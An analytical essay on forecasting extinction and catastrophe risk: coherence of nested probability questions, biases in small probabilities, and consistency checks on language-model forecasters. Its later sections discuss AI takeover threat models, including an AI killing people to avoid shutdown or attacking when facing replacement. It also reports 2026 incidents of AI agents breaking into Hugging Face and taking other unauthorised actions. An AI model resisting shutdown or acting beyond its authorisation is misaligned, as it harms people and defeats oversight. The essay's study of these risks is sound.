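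A related question is whether Metaculus will still predict, by 2040, that AI poses a global catastrophic risk. The median answer of 145 forecasters was 85% (Metaculus, 2018). This question will resolve 60 years before the series closes, but it measures forecasters' opinions rather than the risk itself. If they have stopped worrying by then, AI may have become safer, or people may have got used to living with it.

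## Consistency between nested catastrophe questions

Forecasts about nested catastrophes have to be consistent with each other, and anyone can check whether they are without waiting until 2100. This check can reveal some of the mistakes that forecasters make on a severity ladder, but not others, such as stating every probability far too high.

### Seven answers that break the rules

Suppose a forecaster gives these made-up probabilities for events before 2100.

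| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies | 10% |
| At least 95% of humanity dies | 1% |
| Extinction | 2% |
| Extinction, if at least 10% of humanity dies | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 1.5% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.6% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.4% |

A catastrophe cannot be more likely than a less severe one whose definition includes it. Extinction is one way for at least 95% of humanity to die, so if the probability of at least 95% dying is 1%, the probability of extinction cannot exceed 1%.

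A forecaster's probability of extinction must equal her probability of the smaller catastrophe multiplied by her probability that it leads to extinction. If she gives 10% for the first and 5% for the second, the product is 0.5%, a quarter of the 2% she gave for extinction itself.

If each extinction counts under only one cause, the probabilities of extinction from each cause cannot add up to more than the total probability of extinction. One forecaster's add up to 2.5%, although she gave extinction only 2%. The cause shares in Metaculus's Ragnarök series can add up to more than 100% because smaller catastrophes can happen more than once.

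She can make her answers consistent in many ways. She could lower her probability of extinction to 0.5% and reduce the probabilities of the three causes to match. Or she could keep extinction at 2%, raise the 95% rung to 4% and the conditional answer to 20%, and lower the probabilities of the causes slightly. Both sets of answers are consistent, but the probability of extinction is four times as high in the second.

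In a betting market, a forecaster can lose money by giving inconsistent answers. A trader could pay this forecaster $1 for a ticket worth $100 if at least 95% of humanity dies, and sell her a $2 ticket worth $100 if humanity goes extinct. If extinction happens, the two $100 payouts cancel out. Otherwise the trader owes nothing, so he always makes at least $1. But he might have to wait until 2100 to be sure of that profit, so few people would bother to correct prices this way.

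### Detailed stories and long lists

People are most prone to judge a specific event more likely than a broader event that includes it when the specific event makes a better story. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked other students how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for one caused by a Californian earthquake.

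Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a 1982 conference, half of a group of 115 gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other half gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would happen.

Nobody in these two experiments saw both versions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But in the paper's best-known experiment, students compared the options directly. After reading about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cared about social justice, 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

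The format of a question can prevent many of these errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the higher figure to the second group. When they instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did.

A forecaster who has just read about an AI system that copies itself, designs a virus and hides it in the food supply could give this scenario a higher probability than another forecaster gives to extinction from any cause. Organisers can guard against this by asking each forecaster the specific and the general question side by side.

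Splitting a category into a list can also raise the total probability people give it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked Stanford students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it an average probability of 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave answers that added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure was 32% as a single category and 53% as a list of accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. Tversky and Koehler argue that naming a possibility reminds people of it and makes the evidence for it more vivid.

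On this account, adding up separate forecasts for AI, pathogens and nuclear war should give a higher extinction risk than asking one general question. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, however, the superforecasters' medians for five causes added up to only about half their median for extinction as a whole. This doesn't refute the theory, because medians for separate causes need not add up to the overall median, and the list had no category for other causes. Even the larger effect in the experiment would raise an estimate only from 1% to about 1.7%.

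### The compression of small probabilities

People also tend to squeeze very different probabilities into a narrow range. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group that car accidents killed 50,000. That group's typical estimates were around 180 deaths from botulism, which killed about two people a year, and around 26,000 from heart disease, which killed about 740,000. Their estimates therefore made heart disease about 140 times as deadly as botulism, when it was actually about 370,000 times as deadly.

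If forecasters compressed the probabilities on a severity ladder to the same extent, they would greatly overestimate the probability of extinction given a global catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe is really 1,000 times as likely as extinction. The two causes of death imply that a ratio of R shrinks to roughly R^0.39, so a forecaster would judge the catastrophe only about 14 times as likely. Her answers would imply a 7% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, instead of 0.1%, and would still satisfy every rule above.

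Nobody knows whether forecasts of extinction are compressed this much. Newspapers report botulism more readily than heart disease, which may explain some of the error in the experiment. But the tendency also appears in people who understand probability. In *An Experimental Study of the Auction-Value of an Uncertain Outcome* (Preston and Baratta, 1948), participants bid for chances to win a prize. They paid too much for small chances, such as 1% or 5%, and too little for chances of 25% or more. Professors of mathematics, statistics and psychology showed the same pattern as students.

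The estimates of deaths also depended on which example people saw first. People told the number of deaths from car accidents gave estimates two to five times as high as people told that electrocution killed 1,000 people a year.

### Percentages or "one in X"

A much larger effect of this kind appeared in the public survey that accompanied the tournament. College graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The organisers then surveyed the same sample again, asking for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages. They also showed people ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

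| Median of the public | Original question | With reference events and "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000 and the one for AI by a factor of 600,000.

The new median for extinction was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president, which suggests that many people were answering relative to the events on the list. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely events. Karger told 80,000 Hours that several participants chose the lowest number on offer. They may not have known what such numbers mean, or they may have been trying to say that the risk was very low, in which case their answers can hardly be read as probabilities.

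The original 5% may be no more meaningful. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. Many people rarely use percentages below 1%, so they may say "a few percent" to mean "unlikely".

Reference events can also improve an answer. During the interview, Karger asked his host, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she raised her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of around one in 50,000. But Rodriguez knew enough about stings and lightning to compare them, and nobody knows as much about extinction.

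The survey changed the response format and added reference events at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change mattered more. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament, one reader suspected that the effect came from the list of tiny probabilities. Another thought the format would matter even with few examples, because 0.1% sounds low and one in a thousand sounds high. The first reader proposed a test in which some people would answer in percentages after seeing very unlikely events, and others would answer in odds after seeing fairly common ones. If only the first group gave tiny probabilities, that would suggest the list was the cause.

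An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller one would matter. If the new format lowered the superforecasters' 1% forecast for extinction only a thousandfold, the new forecast would be 0.001%. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the format on either group.

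### Practising on known risks

The institute wants to find out which format gives the most accurate answers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about its plans after the tournament, lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities as one of five research topics.

Low probabilities are hard to study because ordinary scoring needs an enormous number of questions. If 100 events each have a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none will happen, and someone who gave each a 1% chance will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0001. An experiment led by Pavel Atanasov avoids this problem by using risks whose frequency is already known from records, such as death by lightning, so researchers can compare each answer with the true frequency.

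Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers than others, but he did not know whether this would hold in a larger sample. He also suggested moving gradually towards harder questions, such as how likely a random person will be to die from lightning 50 years from now. The records would then be less relevant but still of some use. A format that works on such questions would be a better choice for questions about extinction than an untested one, although people might still make different mistakes about an event that has never happened.

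### Forecasts of exactly zero

Some participants in the tournament gave probabilities lower than one in 15 million. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that five of the 157 forecasts for extinction from any cause by 2100 were exactly zero, all five from superforecasters. Seven of the 163 forecasts for extinction from AI were also zero, as were ten of the 161 for extinction from nuclear war. The lowest forecast above zero was one in a trillion, for nuclear war.

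These answers affect some averages far more than others. The geometric mean of n forecasts is the nth root of their product, so a single zero makes it zero. Researchers often prefer it for small probabilities because it gives equal weight to equal ratios, but they must decide how to handle zeros. The table shows the annual probability of extinction from nuclear war under three ways of handling them.

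| | Zeros left out | Zeros replaced by one in a trillion by 2100 | Zeros kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0208% | 0.0195% | 0.0195% |
| Median | 0.00128% | slightly lower | slightly lower |
| Geometric mean | 0.00094% | 0.00026% | 0 |

Replacing the zeros with one in a quadrillion instead would lower the geometric mean further, to 0.00017%. The zeros barely change the arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the highest forecasts and is 22 times the geometric mean even without them. Grilo leaves the zeros out of all his averages because he thinks nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. He supposes that the forecasters who answered zero meant an astronomically low number. If so, leaving them out makes the average too high, because it removes only people who thought extinction was extremely unlikely.

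Disagreement between forecasters matters even more than the choice of average. For extinction from AI, again excluding forecasts of zero, the 95th-percentile forecast was 489,000 times the 5th-percentile forecast.

If a forecaster really means that the probability of extinction, P(U), is zero, then P(U|c) must also be zero for every event c that she considers possible, so no warning sign could raise her estimate. Her zero at the top of the severity ladder is still consistent with any probability on the lower rungs.

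### Consistency as an early score

A forecaster who fixes an inconsistency can be sure of a better Brier score. For example, the forecaster could replace the 1% for the death of at least 95% of humanity and the 2% for extinction with 1.5% for both. The table shows the sum of the Brier scores on the two questions, where lower is better.

| What happens | Original answers | Both at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
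| Neither event | 0.00050 | 0.00045 |
| At least 95% die, but some survive | 0.98050 | 0.97045 |
| Extinction | 1.94050 | 1.94045 |

The repaired answers score better in every row. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that such a repair can always improve inconsistent forecasts. But the gain is only 0.00005 if neither event happens, and the true probability might be far from 1.5%.

There is some evidence that consistent people are also more accurate about things that the rules cannot settle. Tetlock and Gardner (2015) report in *Superforecasting* that ordinary forecasters gave the Syrian government a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Superforecasters, who had better records, said 15% and 24%. The ordinary forecasters did not break a rule, since they gave the longer period the higher number, but they had evidently paid little attention to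 the deadline.

Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested the idea more directly. They asked people extra questions logically related to the main ones, adjusted each person's answers to make them consistent, and gave more weight to people whose answers needed little adjustment. The resulting forecasts were up to 30% more accurate than a simple average.

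Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, made analysts' answers consistent and then averaged them, which reduced the average error by 61%, though part of that improvement came from the averaging. The problem had a known correct answer and fairly ordinary probabilities, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts of one-in-a-million events.

### Checks on language models

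*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) extends the same idea to AI systems that make forecasts. It proposes looking for contradictions in a model's answers when people cannot judge whether those answers are correct. The paper reports, for example, that GPT-4 predicted sports records that would improve and then worsen over the years, which is impossible for a record.

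Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, examined whether models with more such contradictions also forecast less accurately. They tested eight language models from that year on resolved questions, some from Metaculus and Manifold and others generated from news articles. They created groups of related questions to test ten consistency rules, and measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. The table shows how closely this measure correlated with the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent models were also less accurate.

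| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event is no likelier than one that it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conditional and unconditional answers multiply out | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same, with a chain of three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The identity behind indicator questions | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

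Inconsistency under the multiplication rule, which a severity ladder relies on, correlated best with Brier scores. Inconsistency under the identity behind indicator questions correlated poorly, although a different measure of inconsistency raised the correlation on the platform questions to 0.77. With so few models and so many comparisons, some of the high correlations may be due to chance. They may also arise because better models are better at everything. A model's error rate on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, correlated with its Brier score at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the figures for all ten rules.

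The measure is also too lenient for very small probabilities. Paleka and colleagues count an inconsistency as a violation if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, which is roughly the profit from a model that gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A model that gave a global catastrophe 0.1% and extinction 1% would allow a profit of only about 0.005. It would pass the check despite making extinction ten times as likely as an event that includes it. A consistency score for extinction forecasts would have to compare ratios of probabilities instead.

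Scoring forecasters on consistency could also encourage them to become consistent without becoming accurate. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, though not the multiplication rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked a model related questions and adjusted the answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the rules it had corrected for, but it did not reliably improve on other rules or make more accurate forecasts.

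All these questions had resolved within a few months. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on 900 questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency still correlates with accuracy over several years.

### Consistent at every rung, and wrong

A forecaster can make any set of answers consistent by choosing a few probabilities and calculating the rest. Someone who puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 30%, the chance of near-extinction given a catastrophe at 40%, and the chance of extinction given near-extinction at 50% must put the chance of extinction at 6%. Someone who answers 1% to all three questions must put it at 0.0001%. Neither has made a logical mistake, but their extinction forecasts differ by a factor of 60,000, so at least one must be badly wrong.

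The rules also can't detect whether a forecaster has exaggerated every probability by the same factor. If all her unconditional probabilities are divided by the same number, larger catastrophes remain less likely than smaller ones, the separate causes still add up to no more than the total, and the probability of each larger catastrophe given the smaller one stays the same. The two versions of the public survey differed in almost exactly this way. One version put extinction from AI at 2% and extinction from any cause at 5%, while the other put them at one in 30 million and one in 15 million. Extinction from AI was the less likely of the two in both versions, so both would have passed a consistency check.

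## Whether AI catastrophes would come in all sizes

A forecaster can believe, without contradiction, that one in a thousand AI catastrophes would end in extinction, or that nearly all would. Some researchers lean towards nearly all, because they think an AI system able to kill a tenth of humanity would go on to kill the rest. Others expect AI to do harm of every size, or to take power from people so slowly that no single event looks like a disaster. Forecasters can learn about large AI disasters from small ones if disasters come in all sizes, but otherwise a decade without any may not be evidence that a large one is unlikely.

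### All or nothing

Nick Bostrom has long argued that threats to humanity's survival differ in kind from familiar dangers. In *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, he points out that people learned to handle ordinary risks by trial and error, and that even the worst disasters so far have not significantly shaped humanity's future. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, retells his best-known illustration, a superintelligent AI system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system has reason to kill people even though it bears them no ill will, because they might switch it off and because it could turn their bodies into paperclips. Killing half of humanity would leave billions of people who still wanted to switch it off.

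The same idea lies behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that the damage an AI system does is not proportional to its ability. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as our early primate ancestors did not get a tenth of the way to the Moon. They argue that a system too weak to defeat humanity makes clumsy mistakes that people can survive and correct, but that it stops making them once it is strong enough to win.

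*But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason to expect no survivors: even an AI system indifferent to people could use the energy stored in living things. If so, losing control and dying out are the same rung of the ladder. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful system that completed one crucial engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He would accept that much risk because he thinks current methods would produce a system almost certain to kill everyone.

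Yudkowsky and Soares do allow for large disasters before extinction. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, that means a tenth of humanity dies, which is enough to resolve the lowest question in the Ragnarök series as yes. They fear that AI companies would then demand freedom to build better AI for pandemic defence. If extinction followed, it would be caused by a different, far more capable AI. The usual idea of a step probability does not fit this story well, because the pandemic itself would never develop into extinction.

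The all-or-nothing view also requires AI systems to know fairly accurately whether they would win. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no warning looks weaker now, partly because AI systems' abilities are uneven and their progress may be slow. A system might be superb at hacking but poor at predicting how governments would react. If its developers were about to replace it, it might attack too early, kill many people and lose. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book does not settle: what happens before the first superhuman system, how hard it is to align AI, and whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

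### Harm by degrees

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, describes a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like*. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to catastrophe if the measurements leave out what matters. A company might raise its users' satisfaction scores every year while those users' lives got worse. He also expects training to produce systems that try to expand their own influence, and these could cause sudden breakdowns.

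In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano explains that people could lose track of what is going on because AI systems would be numerous, fast and deeply expert in their fields. People who deploy a system now often have to understand it well, but AI may take over that work too. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he accepts that there may be no "fire alarm" and that people may not agree about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful existential risk every year.

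On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that he often thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, a measure with no sharp line between catastrophes and lesser losses. He guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. But a 10% expected loss could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything or the certain loss of a tenth, so people could agree on this number and still disagree about whether AI disasters would come in all sizes.

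Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt event ends or permanently cripples humanity, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her example is set in 2040, when automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and nobody can tell real news from fake. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy with domestic problems to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

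The causes in this story build up gradually, but most of the deaths could come suddenly. Before the blackout, AI disasters might all have had low death tolls, just as they would on the all-or-nothing view. The step probability would also rise as society weakened, so an easy recovery from an AI-driven blackout in 2028 would be poor evidence that people could recover from a similar one in 2040.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. Interconnection is a good reason to expect disruption to spread, but not to expect it to be permanent. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, less than half a percent of humanity.

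### Surviving without control

People could also lose control of their future without any disaster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on those people. Labour has earned about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Governments need their citizens' taxes, and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI does most of the work, generates most of the tax revenue and guards the state, governments and companies have less reason to care what people want. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked, because firms and states that kept people in charge would lose out to competitors that did not.

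Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but it makes citizens financially dependent on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment. People might be richer and safer than today but have little say in how the economy or the state is run. In absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces so many workers that people cannot meet their basic needs.

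A severity ladder based on deaths misses relative disempowerment. If eight billion prosperous people in 2100 had no influence over anything important, every question about population loss would resolve no. The broader target question that sceptics and concerned forecasters debated in 2023 would also resolve no, because it required extinction or a collapse in population or economic output. Kulveit and colleagues would still call such disempowerment an existential catastrophe if it were permanent.

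A ladder of lost influence would need other measures. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how complex legislation has become. Statisticians could report these every year instead of waiting until 2100. But nobody knows at what point human influence becomes critically weak, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question.

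These measures could also fail the way surrogate endpoints do in medicine. A law that made firms employ well-paid human figureheads would keep labour's share of GDP high even if AI made all the decisions. A falling share could be harmless if people owned the AI systems and could still direct them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would give up control so quietly. He criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for including only feedback that makes the risks worse and neglecting the protests, political movements and conflicts that could slow or reverse the process. This is slightly unfair, since Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and Kulveit et al. discuss protest and regulation, though mostly to explain why these might fail.

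Jedlička also argues that people's expectation of advanced AI, not just the technology, may cause the most consequential disruption. For instance, a government might bomb a rival's data centres to stop it from building superintelligence, and start a war that kills 100 million people. Forecasters would then have to decide whether the war counted as an AI disaster, even though no AI system had done anything wrong.

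### Three rungs in 2008

The gaps between a forecaster's answers on different rungs give some idea of which view she holds. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants at a conference in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The biosecurity estimates discussed earlier used two of the survey's extinction figures. The table gives the medians for all three rungs, and the last two columns show the second and third medians, each divided by the one before it.

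| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Step from million to billion | Step from billion to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 50% | 100% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 20% | 50% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 20% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 31% | 13% |
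| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 33% | 10% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% | 7% | 3% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 8% | 1% |

The AI medians come closer to the all-or-nothing view than those in any other row. If they were one person's forecasts, that person would be certain that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. Treated the same way, the medians for natural pandemics imply a 1% chance of extinction if a pandemic killed a billion people.

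The wording of the question probably contributed to this result, because it covered only deaths caused by superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect any survivable disaster to come from a weaker system, so even the survey's lower rungs mainly cover AI that they think would leave no survivors.

Equal medians also don't prove that participants gave equal answers, especially since people tend to choose round numbers such as 5%. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend treating the results with caution. They excluded blank answers, although some of these may have meant zero.

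Later forecasters have left more room for AI disasters that stop partway. A billion people was about 15% of humanity in 2008, not far from the 10% rung that later studies use. The medians in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament imply that an AI disaster reaching that rung would have an 18% chance of ending in extinction according to superforecasters, and 25% according to AI experts. The Metaculus community's forecast that such a disaster would reach near-extinction fell from 68% in October 2024 to 22% by August 2025. In the debate between sceptics and concerned forecasters, the concerned group was closer to the all-or-nothing view. Its medians imply that a disaster killing 60% of humanity would become an existential catastrophe 63% of the time, compared with 12% for the sceptics.

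A middling step probability can arise even if no one expects disasters of intermediate size. A group would average 25% if three quarters of its members thought an AI catastrophe would never lead to extinction and the rest thought it always would. A single forecaster could also give 25% because she is unsure which view is right.

### When a disaster lowers the forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives each view a 50% chance of being right and wants to know what a mid-sized AI disaster, with perhaps a million deaths, would imply about the risk of extinction. The probabilities are made up.

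| | Harm is graded | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this view is right | 50% | 50% |
| Mid-sized disaster within ten years | 70% | 10% |
| Extinction | 2% | 10% |
| Chance that this view is right, after a disaster | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Chance that this view is right, after a quiet decade | 25% | 75% |

Her starting forecast of extinction is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%, or 6%. A disaster is seven times as likely if harm is graded, so it would raise her confidence in that view to 87.5%. Her forecast of extinction would then be

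0.875 × 2% + 0.125 × 10% = 3%.

A quiet decade is three times as likely if AI is all or nothing. After one, her forecast would be

0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%.

A disaster that killed a million people would therefore halve her forecast of extinction, from 6% to 3%, while ten years without one would raise it by a third, to 8%. This is coherent, though it sounds perverse, because the disaster would be evidence that dangerous AI systems do damage people can survive, and its absence would be evidence that the first real disaster will kill everyone. She gives the disaster a 40% chance, and 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 8% is 6%, as the identity behind indicator questions requires.

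The calculation assumes that the disaster does nothing to the risk itself. If Kasirzadeh is right, each disruption leaves society less able to withstand the next one. Suppose the disaster also raises the risk of extinction on the graded view from 2% to 8%. The forecast after a disaster becomes

0.875 × 8% + 0.125 × 10% = 8.25%.

The same event now raises her forecast from 6% to about 8%, when before it would have lowered it to 3%.

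Her original 2% can't have accounted for this increase. If, on the graded view, she expected a 70% chance of a disaster and an 8% risk of extinction after one, her extinction risk on that view would have been at least 5.6%. Either the extra danger surprised her or she meant the 2% to apply only after a quiet decade. In the second case, her risk on the graded view should have been 6.2% from the start and her overall forecast 8.1%. That forecast would rise to 8.25% after a disaster and fall to 8% after a quiet decade, so learning which happened would hardly change it.

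On the conditional trees study's measure of informativeness, the disaster question scores about 2.6% of the maximum in the original example, more than most of the questions superforecasters rated in that study. It scores practically zero in the corrected version. A conditional forecast on a mid-sized disaster is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster also explains how likely she thinks each view is and how the disaster would affect the risk.

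### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed other unauthorised actions by their systems that year. These events were far less severe than any rung counted in millions of deaths, but they happened outside the laboratory and affected organisations that had not agreed to take part.

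Someone who thinks harm is graded can read the incidents as mild cases and expect worse ones to follow. On the accumulative view, it also matters whether the incidents weakened computer networks or people's trust in them. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in 2025 that people had collectively shrugged off earlier signs of misbehaviour, and predicted that slightly more competent escape attempts would not be news. The 2026 incidents did make the news, but that doesn't refute their main claim, which is about systems strong enough to win.

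A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". One person may take an incident as a warning while another dismisses it as a minor bug that is easy to fix. Incidents that are likely on both views also barely change a forecast, which supports his point. Suppose the forecaster in the example had given incidents like these a 90% chance on the graded view and an 80% chance on the all-or-nothing view. Seeing them would raise her confidence in the graded view only from 50% to 53% and lower her forecast of extinction from 6% to 5.8%.

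A larger event might not be much clearer. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, whose writers share Yudkowsky and Soares's view, lists conditions an event must meet to lead to effective action. For example, it must come early enough and surprise people, and they must blame AI and oppose its further development. Cyberattacks may not surprise people, because people have got used to them. When one disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved.

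A pandemic that AI helped cause might not be counted as an AI catastrophe, because scientists may be unable to tell whether someone used AI to design the pathogen. The company that ran the AI system might have deleted the records or want to hide them, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts. This is also a problem for severity ladders that are split by cause, since such a pandemic might resolve the question about engineered pathogens to yes, or even the one about natural pathogens, while the AI question resolves to no.

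### Thresholds in law

Some recent laws set rungs much closer to the events seen so far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must report a loss of control over a model if it causes a death or injury. In some cases, they must also report a model that deceives them to get around their safety controls, even if nobody is hurt.

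New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

These thresholds are useful because reports could reach regulators within days, and several years of reports might show how quickly incidents become rarer as they get worse. But the 10% rung is about 800 million deaths, or 16 million times California's threshold of 50. If AI disasters followed a power law with an exponent of 1.5, roughly as wars do, one in 4,000 incidents with at least 50 deaths would reach that rung. Nobody has evidence that they follow such a law, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the reports will cover only systems that were too weak to defeat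 humanity.
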